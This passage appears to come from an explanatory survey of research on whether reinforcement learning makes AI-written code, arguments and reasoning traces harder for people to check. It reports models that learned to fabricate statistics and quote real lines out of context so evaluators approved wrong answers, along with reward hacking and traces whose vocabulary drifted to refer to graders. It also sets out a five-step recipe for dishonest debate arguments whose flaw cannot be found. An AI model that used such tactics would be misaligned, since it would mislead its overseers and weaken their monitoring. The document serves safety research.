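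*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning cut the median number of steps an agent took from 150 to 98 on one set of 113 tasks. The trained agent kept better track of existing behaviour that its edits had to preserve. A shorter record could help a reviewer because there is less to inspect, but each step may be harder to understand, and the comparison measured performance, not readability.

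In these experiments, whether reinforcement learning makes code harder to check seems to depend on what the reward measures. Rewarding verification can improve the agent's tests, while rewarding code for passing only a few easy cases can make wrong code more convincing. The field still lacks a study that trains a large, modern model on thorough tests and has people try to find the errors in its code at several checkpoints.

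### What maintainers accept

The studies of finished code instead examine the quality of the code that people now have to review. Test scores are becoming a poor guide to this, because when almost every solution passes, the tests can't show which ones a programmer would want to keep. By September 2026, the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks, according to Kadam.

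In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR had four software project maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The set also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR therefore scaled the results against that rate, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

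Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, but only some of them for how the code was written. Those changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which shows that the tests missed errors.

The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor could. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. Newer models did not consistently write worse code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models. Acceptance by maintainers appeared to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at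 the best model of each period.

A later benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), builds maintainers' standards into the score. Its creators work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and they wrote its 150 tasks with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on, such as correctness or staying within the scope of the task. Otherwise its score depends on a weighted list of criteria that includes style and readability. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

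In one task, Opus 4.8 had to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` that would handle every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, it used the helper for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as if the helper had handled every line, so a test that compares the output won't detect the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file. To change the program safely, a reader has to know that the helper doesn't handle every line.

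The low scores don't measure how many solutions are hard to read. Readability is usually a weighted item, not a condition for passing, so even a clear solution scores zero if it does the wrong thing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the updated version also gives zero to runs that consulted a source containing the solution.

### How code changes over a long task

A single bug fix may look acceptable even if the agent's habits would eventually make a project unmanageable. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets new requirements and must extend its earlier code.

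They measured complexity that builds up in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function gets a mass, equal to its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines:

mass = complexity × √lines

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12. Erosion is therefore 200/248, or about 81%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

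Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven command-line options with almost identical pairs of branches, when one helper function could have handled them all. A reviewer would have to compare every pair to make sure none contained a mistake.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. On average, highly complex functions contained 68% of the complexity in the agents' code and 34% in the human projects. Verbosity averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the human projects. They report that the agents' code also got worse several times faster per step, but this comparison is less convincing because each step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is one saved change that may alter only a few lines.

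GPT-5.5 solved the most stages and had the lowest erosion and verbosity of the 15 agents, but both measures rose slightly across three successive versions of Claude Opus. Neither pattern shows the effect of training, because the models differ in too many ways. Telling three of the GPT models to avoid wasteful code reduced erosion by about a third to more than a half. However, the code usually still deteriorated from stage to stage, and the agents solved slightly fewer stages.

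Results differ for shorter samples. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, analysed more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code and had fewer maintainability problems, but it contained more unused parts and more high-risk security flaws. Kadam found that maintainability rose with general capability across thirteen current models. Both results are compatible with SlopCodeBench, since a model can write tidy short programs and still let code quality decline over a long project.

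Evidence from real projects is similarly mixed. Kadam describes a study which found that adopting Cursor's coding tool was followed by a large but temporary increase in development speed, then a lasting increase in code complexity and code analyser warnings. The study compares projects before and after adoption, so it measures the tool's effect on a team's code, not the effect of training on a model.

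### When a readability score misleads

Nearly all of these studies measure features of code rather than whether people can find its errors, and those features can be misleading. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) examined code that GPT-4o had reorganised without changing the code's behaviour. The average readability score fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, partly because the model had added helper functions. In one case, it removed duplicated arithmetic by passing small unnamed functions into a shared helper, so a reader had to jump between several places to understand a single calculation.

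This caution also applies to Wen and colleagues' count of helper functions. A well-named helper lets a reader check one thing at a time, but a needless one can hide a simple step. The paper on refactoring adds that readability scores don't always match how well people understand code.

Agents can also fail to simplify code when they are trying to make it more readable. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) studied changes that agents had made for this purpose in real projects. The code became longer in 71.5% of cases, though some of the extra lines may have been helpful explanations. Cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how complicated the code's logic is, fell in only 9.7%.

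### Errors that reviewers miss

Only a few studies look directly at missed errors, and they show that readable code is not always checkable. In Kadam's tests on realistic security tasks, leading agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. Ordinary tests check whether a program does its job and seldom try to attack it. Kadam also cites a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. That study predates today's agents, but it compared people's confidence with the actual security of their code, which code analysers can't do.

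AI reviewers could do some of the checking, but they also have blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions, one per function. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step too early. For bugs that took specialist knowledge to recognise, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

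In one of the failures, a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were in order, missed the wrong method, and declared the function correct. Splitting the function into clearer pieces would not have helped much, because nothing in the code showed which method the job required. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer needs a written statement of what the program is supposed to do.

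## Arguments that persuade or tangle

People can run a program they doubt, but they can check an argument only by reading it and any evidence it cites. In the other half of their study, Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the reward depends on how good an argument looks, again looking for misleading outputs that no developer intended.

### Three minutes with a long story

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The team kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it.

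The team first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

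Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged arguments written before and after the reinforcement learning. The team tried out 45 people and dropped those with very low accuracy, especially any who blindly agreed with the model. The evaluators could see the whole passage but had only three minutes per question. Most people need around 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could look for relevant lines but not read everything. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

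The share of correct answers barely changed in either run, but evaluators approved more of them and made more mistakes:

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Part of it may come from indecision, because the team counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection even when the answer was right. Indecision doesn't raise the false positive rate, because "I'm not sure" about a wrong answer counts as correct.

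The statistical evidence is stronger here than in the programming experiment. Between 71% and 76% of evaluators became less accurate, with a p-value of 0.003 for each run. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they hadn't stopped trying. After it, more of them accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence, whereas the programmers had mostly gone no higher than 75%.

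### How the wrong arguments improved

Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. One question, about open-access journals (which anyone can read for free), asked what would follow from redirecting funds. Both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The starting model argued loosely that publishers would invest what they saved. The trained model produced quotations about economic studies, including one about a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

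Even if those figures are real, they describe national economies, not publishers' income, so the evaluator could have rejected the argument without opening the passage. But the evaluator apparently took precise numbers in quotation marks as proof.

The model also picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one story, beings called the Belphins govern Earth, and the question is whether they are robots or an alien race. The starting model and the trained model both wrongly argued for the alien race. An evaluator noticed that the starting model's quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model chose lines suggesting that the Belphins came from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted them as the evidence needed.

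Training also changed the logic of the model's arguments. The starting model sometimes defended one option at length and then chose the other, which a reader can catch without knowing the story. When the trained model was wrong, it argued for its answer from start to finish. Its mistakes about cause and effect were also subtler than the starting model's, which evaluators had often recognised at once.

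These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often each kind of change occurred. Some of the changes also make checking harder than others. An invented quotation may convince a hurried reader, but a text search exposes it. A real quotation taken out of context passes that search, so the reader has to understand the surrounding text. The loss of self-contradictions is the hardest to repair, because they gave readers an easy reason to be suspicious and no tool can bring them back.

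### What the reward model could not see

In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model was given the story. Each received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. Without the story, a reward model can't check whether an answer is right or a quotation is real, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

The policy had a similar problem. The training code cut its input to roughly 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

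The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the policy could only learn to argue well for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The released starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time, so the habit began before the reinforcement learning.

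They then fixed the run that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that could take in long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had slipped from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. (Their plot of the training run shows a rise from 36% to 70% instead.) Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the reward hacking had vanished.

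This seriously weakens the original interpretation. When a model had the information needed to answer and was trained on the same kind of reward, it mostly learned to answer correctly.

It is less clear which repair removed the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and instructions without the story, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. Restoring the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but changing the model or instructions was enough to stop the reward hacking. This doesn't fit well with their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

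Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking as the reward rising while accuracy fell. Their definition would exclude a run in which the reward rose and accuracy stayed flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found with people, whose approval rose while correctness barely moved. Chandna and colleagues did not use human judges, who alone could show whether the arguments in the new runs had become more misleading. They also left the task-specific reward model untested, although they expect it to have the same flaw. They explain that each run took eight large processors about three days, on an academic budget.

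The repaired model's 72% accuracy doesn't show how convincing its wrong answers are. Suppose people accepted 70.2% of them, the same rate as for the original trained model. They would then accept about 20 of the 28 wrong answers in every 100. Before training, 51 answers in 100 were wrong and people accepted 46.7% of those, or about 24. People would therefore end up with slightly fewer false beliefs than before training, even though they had become much worse at noticing a wrong answer.

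### The reply, and what survives

As with the programming experiment, the original team replied that the limits were part of a realistic design. People who rate answers rarely have time to check a long reference text, so a reward model without the text is in a similar position. The team also maintained that the misleading behavior was unintended.

Part of this argument is persuasive, since visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena often ask about things they can't verify, and reward models do learn from their choices. But the evaluators in this experiment could read the story, so a reward model without it is a much weaker judge than the people it stood in for. The shortened input to the policy is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with how people judge and kept the policy from working out most of the right answers.

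Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never disclosed these choices. An appendix table does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw some of it. Few readers could therefore have worked out the truth.

Another run in the original paper helps separate the causes. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose far less than with the reward models. If this run used the same shortened stories, the policy must have had at least some room to improve, and the reward models failed to push it that way. But the explanations did not improve. They were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "I'm not sure". This resembles the result for grade-school mathematics, where rewarding right answers left the written reasoning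 of little use to readers.

The human measurements still hold after the reanalysis. People with the text at hand approved many more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that couldn't check them. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training does this when the model has the information it needs to be right. It is better evidence about situations where both the model and its judge lack the facts. This can happen when someone asks about a document that the model has only partly read, but the study doesn't show how common such situations are. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment reveals about it.

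### Flaws that nobody can locate

Someone with the story and a few hours could have refuted every argument in that experiment. Other arguments are hard for even a patient expert to refute. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe encountering such arguments while testing a method called debate.

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The debaters are meant to narrow their disagreement to one small point, so that the person can judge an argument without reading all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system defends the code, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function and narrow their disagreement to a single call to a library, then to which version of the library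 is installed, so the judge only has to look up the version.

This works if the honest side can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had people play the debaters, arguing about physics problems, and repeatedly saw the dishonest side build an argument whose flaw the honest side couldn't find. They give a recipe for doing this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
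3. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest person would say, and that it would support your answer.
4. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend that claim in the same way, and repeat.

Eventually the dishonest debater either defends something true or has assumed so many false things that almost anything follows from them. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, and the method works best when nobody knows.

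Suppose the finished argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is false, perhaps from a separate calculation, but can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The dishonest debater says every step is fine. A judge with time to examine five steps has a 5% chance of finding the wrong one. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees five sound steps and an honest debater who can't name a mistake.

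The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this kind, because some honest arguments look the same. A correct argument may also need 100 steps, and a dishonest opponent can likewise say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed two honest arguments, and each diagram had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about an individual claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

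The number RSA-2048 provides a cleaner example. It is the product of two huge primes that nobody has found. A fast test can prove that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies this can split the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten parts and claim of each part that it doesn't contain the factor. Nine of these claims are true. If the honest debater could point to the false one, the dishonest debater would split that part into ten again, and so on. Pointing to the right part every time would amount to finding the factor, which neither debater can do.

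Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work in a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in the proof of the test would be much easier to spot. The physics arguments worried them more because they had no such recognizable structure, and Barnes and Christiano could construct a misleading argument for every physics question they were studying. However, they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and the debaters were people, not trained models.

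An argument can be impossible to check in the time available even when each step is short, plain and easy to judge. If judges sample only a few steps, rewarding the arguments they approve would favour such arguments whenever they are easier to produce than correct ones. However, no experiment has yet shown that training produces them, and Barnes later said that her recipe may not work for every false claim.

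### Rewarding doubt instead of detection

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the problem in 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026. In prover-estimator debate, the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a subclaim where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and after a fixed number of rounds a person judges the remaining subclaim.

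The scoring makes this work. Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, let *p* be Bob's probability for the last subclaim and let *t* be 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. If Alice says that Bob's probability is too low, she earns

*t* − *p*

and if she says that it is too high, she earns *p* − *t*. Bob loses whatever she gains.

Take the argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw. Bob gives every step a probability of 0.99. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so whichever step she picks is true 99 times in 100. If she says that Bob is too low, her average reward is

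0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She also earns nothing on average by saying that Bob's estimate is too high, so her tangled argument gains her nothing, even though he never found the mistake.

Now suppose that Alice is honest and knows that all 100 steps are true. If Bob again says 0.99, she can truthfully say that he is too low, but she earns only 0.01. Bob loses almost nothing, yet he has cast doubt on the entire argument, because it fails if any step is false. The protocol therefore has trouble rewarding a correct argument that depends on every one of its steps.

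It does much better when the claim can hold even if some of the evidence is wrong. For example, if the claim is "most studies find that this drug works", and two-thirds of them do, Bob has to doubt at least a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the majority. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he gives each of them a probability of about 0.75, and Alice can earn 0.25 by pointing to any one.

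Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this difference formally. They call a way of breaking down a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the overall verdict has at most a probability ρε of changing. The drug example has ρ = 4, and the 100-step argument has ρ = 100. The training needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, getting a useful signal takes about 4³ = 64 debates in the drug example and 100³ = 1,000,000 in the 100-step argument.

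Bob also has a reason to stay honest from round to round, because Alice gets a reward whenever his probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability he gave earlier for the claim they support. If he lies about the main claim, he must either keep lying until the person's verdict exposes him or switch to the truth and contradict himself.

### What the protocol needs

The proof has several assumptions, some of them demanding. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, not just the original question. Bob must know roughly as much as Alice. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, Irving said the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model, because she can then steer the argument in ways Bob can't follow. The person judging at the end must also get simple claims right. When a reader asked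 what would happen if people were systematically biased, Irving replied that this is a big issue and needs more work.

The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it applies to what training encourages, and an individual verdict may still be wrong.

The proven bound on how much computation Bob needs includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break claims into a few pieces at a time. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

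Without stability, the protocol may not be useful, but it is no less safe. Bob can defeat a fragile argument from Alice even if it is correct, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting obfuscated ones.

Barnes's main objection is that the protocol sidesteps the problem she posed. Anyone can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficult part is accepting complicated arguments that are honest. The clearest example of an honest argument that would be ignored is a proof that needs every step to be correct. She doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving largely concede the point, writing that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. More hopefully, Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have built sturdier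 arguments from independent pieces of evidence.

A newer protocol removes some of the weaknesses but not this one. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can object that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice says two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim when no majority does, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Those are among the two-thirds she counts as support, so a random pick from that two-thirds catches a lie at least one time in four. But if she says 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misdescribed paper is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

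This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it asks people for verdicts but assumes nothing about how they reach them. Fragile arguments will still take a lot of work to check under any such protocol. These results are theorems, and neither protocol has yet been used to train a language model.

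### Proofs that only a machine reads

One bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof, but a machine can check the proof completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems supply proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

Obfuscation doesn't help against a program like Lean. A judge who can examine only five steps can't fully check the 100-step argument, but Lean examines every step and would do so for 100 million. That is why mathematicians can accept the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis without reading them.

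A person still has to read the statement the machine has proved, because Lean can confirm that the statement follows from its definitions and basic assumptions but not that it means what people think it means. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because that number system has no negatives, so a theorem that uses subtraction can pass the check and still differ from the one a reader has in mind.

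A result in computer science shows how much can depend on a definition. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*² steps, and many researchers had assumed that the exponent could not fall below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network could not fall below 3. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that both assumptions are false, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

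Anyone relying on a formal version of the 3SUM result would need to check how it defines the list and what counts as a step. If the list could contain only whole numbers up to *n*¹·⁵ in size, the theorem would be true and the machine would accept its proof, but the result would not be new, because a standard method already handles such small numbers in far fewer than *n*² steps. These definitions may fill a page while the proof fills hundreds, so the reader has far less to check, but an expert needs to read that page closely.

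The history of this proof also shows why people still want to read proofs that a machine could check. An internal Anthropic model produced the original version, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. To get the stronger result, they had to understand why the argument works, which they could not have learned from a certificate of correctness.

Mathematicians' comments on other AI proofs point to the same division of labour. Terence Tao complains that polished writing no longer signals good mathematics, which is a reason to rely on machine checks instead of style. But a machine check is not enough, because Anders Hansen found that the published paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem contained different arguments. A reader of an AI-written paper still has to establish that the formal statement matches the claim and that the explanation matches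 the proof that passed the check.

The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on the theory of debate had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall chance of being true. Three researchers who joined the paper found and fixed the mistake. The acknowledgements also credit Lean, a proof checker, with rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. A proof checker can expose such gaps, but people had to decide what "stable" should mean.

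## Reasoning traces that people and weaker models cannot follow

Training that scores only the answer leaves the wording of the reasoning trace free to change. Later training on human preferences usually rewards clear prose and tidy formatting in the answer, so the answer can stay in good English even as the trace becomes stranger.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) documents this split in finished models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, three open models from Chinese developers, often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and non-English characters into their traces, then wrote perfectly coherent final answers. One trace about a chemistry question contains "gem jer eats SAND the protonation-bids" but still reaches the correct number of products, three. A Claude model could not explain the passage when a researcher asked it to.

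The same model writes both the reasoning trace and the answer, so training that makes answers plainer can also make the trace plainer. This may be one reason some developers' traces read like ordinary English.

### Filler, new meanings, missing steps and length

Some traces contain filler with no apparent meaning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a trace from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A reader can't tell which of the strange words, if any, matter to the argument.

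A word whose meaning has shifted is harder to notice because the sentence still reads normally. If a model writes "watchers" to mean whatever grades its work, a reader who takes the word literally will misunderstand the passage and have no reason to reread it.

Skipped steps leave no strange words at all, and a reader who can't supply them has to take the result on trust.

A trace may also be too long to check, even if it contains every step in plain English. When Roytburg and colleagues gave exam questions to the open model OpenReasoning-32B, its traces averaged 5,716 tokens, which would take most people more than 15 minutes to read.

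These problems need different remedies. A program might strip out filler, and a glossary might help with words whose meanings have shifted. Restoring a missing step requires adding text, which makes an overlong trace worse.

### Training small models to drift

In autumn 2025, a team in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tried to produce illegible reasoning so that researchers could study it. The team started with two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating R1. It then trained them with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and on Big-Math, a larger collection that includes harder problems. An AI judge, Grok 4 Fast, scored the readability of the traces from 0 to 100.

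The most effective method was to raise the sampling temperature to 1.5 and add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens. On GSM8K, the smaller model wrote more and more nonsense during training, while its accuracy held steady or rose. The same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate runs. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the team saw little or no nonsense. In a longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems, the high temperature produced nonsense without the bonus, and the trained model still wrote some nonsense at the ordinary sampling temperature of 1.

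The useful reasoning stayed readable throughout, with coherent steps between stretches of gibberish. Where a strange token replaced meaningful text, it usually stood in for a name or a phrase introducing the next step. The gibberish likely arises because a high temperature adds unlikely tokens to every attempt, and the attempts that succeed are the ones that continue despite them, so training favours tolerance of noise.

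This is not quite the split that Jose found, because the high temperature spoiled the final answers as well as the traces.

The team also tried to squeeze the reasoning with a token budget. It told the 7-billion-parameter model how many tokens to use and calculated the reward as

reward = C − 0.002 × |budget − length|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a budget of 50, a correct answer that takes 350 tokens earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At 550 tokens, a correct answer earns nothing, the same as a wrong guess of exactly 50 tokens.

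Mild pressure to shorten responses lowered accuracy only slightly. In a run that mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model cut its responses to about 270 tokens when the budget was 10, and its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. But when every problem had a budget of 50 tokens and training continued for about 30,000 examples, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculation and adjusted its text to be exactly 50 tokens long.

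A gentler version ignored deviations of up to 50 tokens and lowered the budgets gradually. The model ended at around 180 tokens per response, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The traces were sometimes incoherent but generally legible. The team was looking for compressed traces that people couldn't read but that still led to right answers, and it found none.

That failure is only mildly reassuring, because a larger model, or one trained with a better reward, might learn a working shorthand instead of learning to guess as this one did. With the first reward formula, long runs sometimes ended with a lower reward than they had reached earlier, so the training was not finding the strategy that earned the most reward.

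In a third set of runs, the team rewarded the model for diverging from its starting point, which developers usually penalize. The model often solved the problem in clear steps and then appended hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Adding meaningless text at the end increases divergence without spoiling the answer. When the team lowered the temperature to 0.3, the traces often stayed fully legible despite the same reward. These runs also show a weakness of KL divergence, the measure in Sullivan and Koller's theorem about drift. It can be large even for a text whose reasoning anyone can follow.

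Demanding too much text may also produce filler. A developer training a small model to forecast events set a target of about 1,000 tokens and penalized outputs that missed it by more than 200. The model began writing sentences that were nearly grammatical but made little sense. With a looser target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, the model wrote normally. The developer had deleted most of the records, so this is an anecdote, but something similar happened in the SPAR team's token-budget runs. When that team's model had 500 tokens to fill, it sometimes invented a second problem and solved that too.

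It is harder to establish whether strange text ever helps a model reason. The SPAR team read the gibberish in its traces and judged that it did not. Jose deleted the illegible parts of R1's traces and had the model continue from what was left, and accuracy fell sharply. The deleted text may have contained part of the reasoning, but accuracy could also have fallen simply because the edited traces were unlike anything R1 would write. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on the original traces and another on traces without the gibberish, then compare their accuracy.

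The SPAR runs show that sampling settings can fill a trace with nonsense without reducing accuracy. They show much less about what long training does to a large model. The starting models could already solve most of the problems, whereas Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model. Also, nobody tested whether people could find errors in the traces.

### Is o3 typical?

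The clearest evidence of changing vocabulary in a large model comes from OpenAI's March 2026 analysis of o3 checkpoints, taken from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in the traces of early checkpoints but became more common in later ones, where they increasingly referred to something outside the situation in the prompt, such as whatever was grading or monitoring the work.

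The researchers had to read extensively by hand to find these terms, whereas repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to spot. Another example is "Redwood", which apparently comes from the name of an AI safety organisation and came to mean almost anything connected with evaluation or deception. In the five tests that OpenAI examined, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI".

In 2026, researchers argued online about how far this generalizes. Some, including a co-author of OpenAI's analysis, held that training on outcomes shifts a model's vocabulary unless the developer acts to prevent it. Others held that o3 is an outlier and that readability depends on the details of each developer's training.

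Some evidence for drift by default comes from outside tests of deception, where a model has special reason to write about graders. In o3's traces, "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times more often than in ordinary web text, and the unusual words are more common on graduate-level science questions than on the deception tests. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with little besides outcome rewards, also mixed languages and repeated itself. In response, DeepSeek gave its successor, R1, example traces to imitate and a reward for keeping to one language. Supporters of this view also cite Kirchner and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which solutions became hard to read when the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

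The sceptics reply that no other model's traces are as strange as o3's. In their experience, traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families are close to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably received more reinforcement learning. If outcome training usually produced text like o3's, they argue, another developer using a simple recipe and ignoring readability would have got the same result. OpenAI's later models may have inherited habits from o3, so they add little independent evidence. One sceptic also said that the new terms amount to very little of a language.

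The sceptics also doubt Jose's results. One read hundreds of traces from several open models without finding comparable gibberish. Another pointed out that Jose's illegibility scores for R1-Zero and R1 are nearly the same, at 4.59 and 4.30. Either DeepSeek's remedies barely worked or the score doesn't capture the difference they made.

The dispute changed when the first side reported that most of o3's long loops of words like "disclaim" appeared during the safety training that followed the main reinforcement learning. In that stage, o3 learned partly by imitating example traces. Traces from before the safety training show shifted vocabulary but not the extreme repetition.

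This finding helps both sides. It distinguishes gradual changes of meaning, which did happen under outcome training, from the loops o3 is notorious for, which both sides think are useless. But it also shows that training directly on a trace can make the trace less readable, which surprised people on both sides. A sceptic can fairly ask how the same kind of pressure could explain why other developers' traces are so clear.

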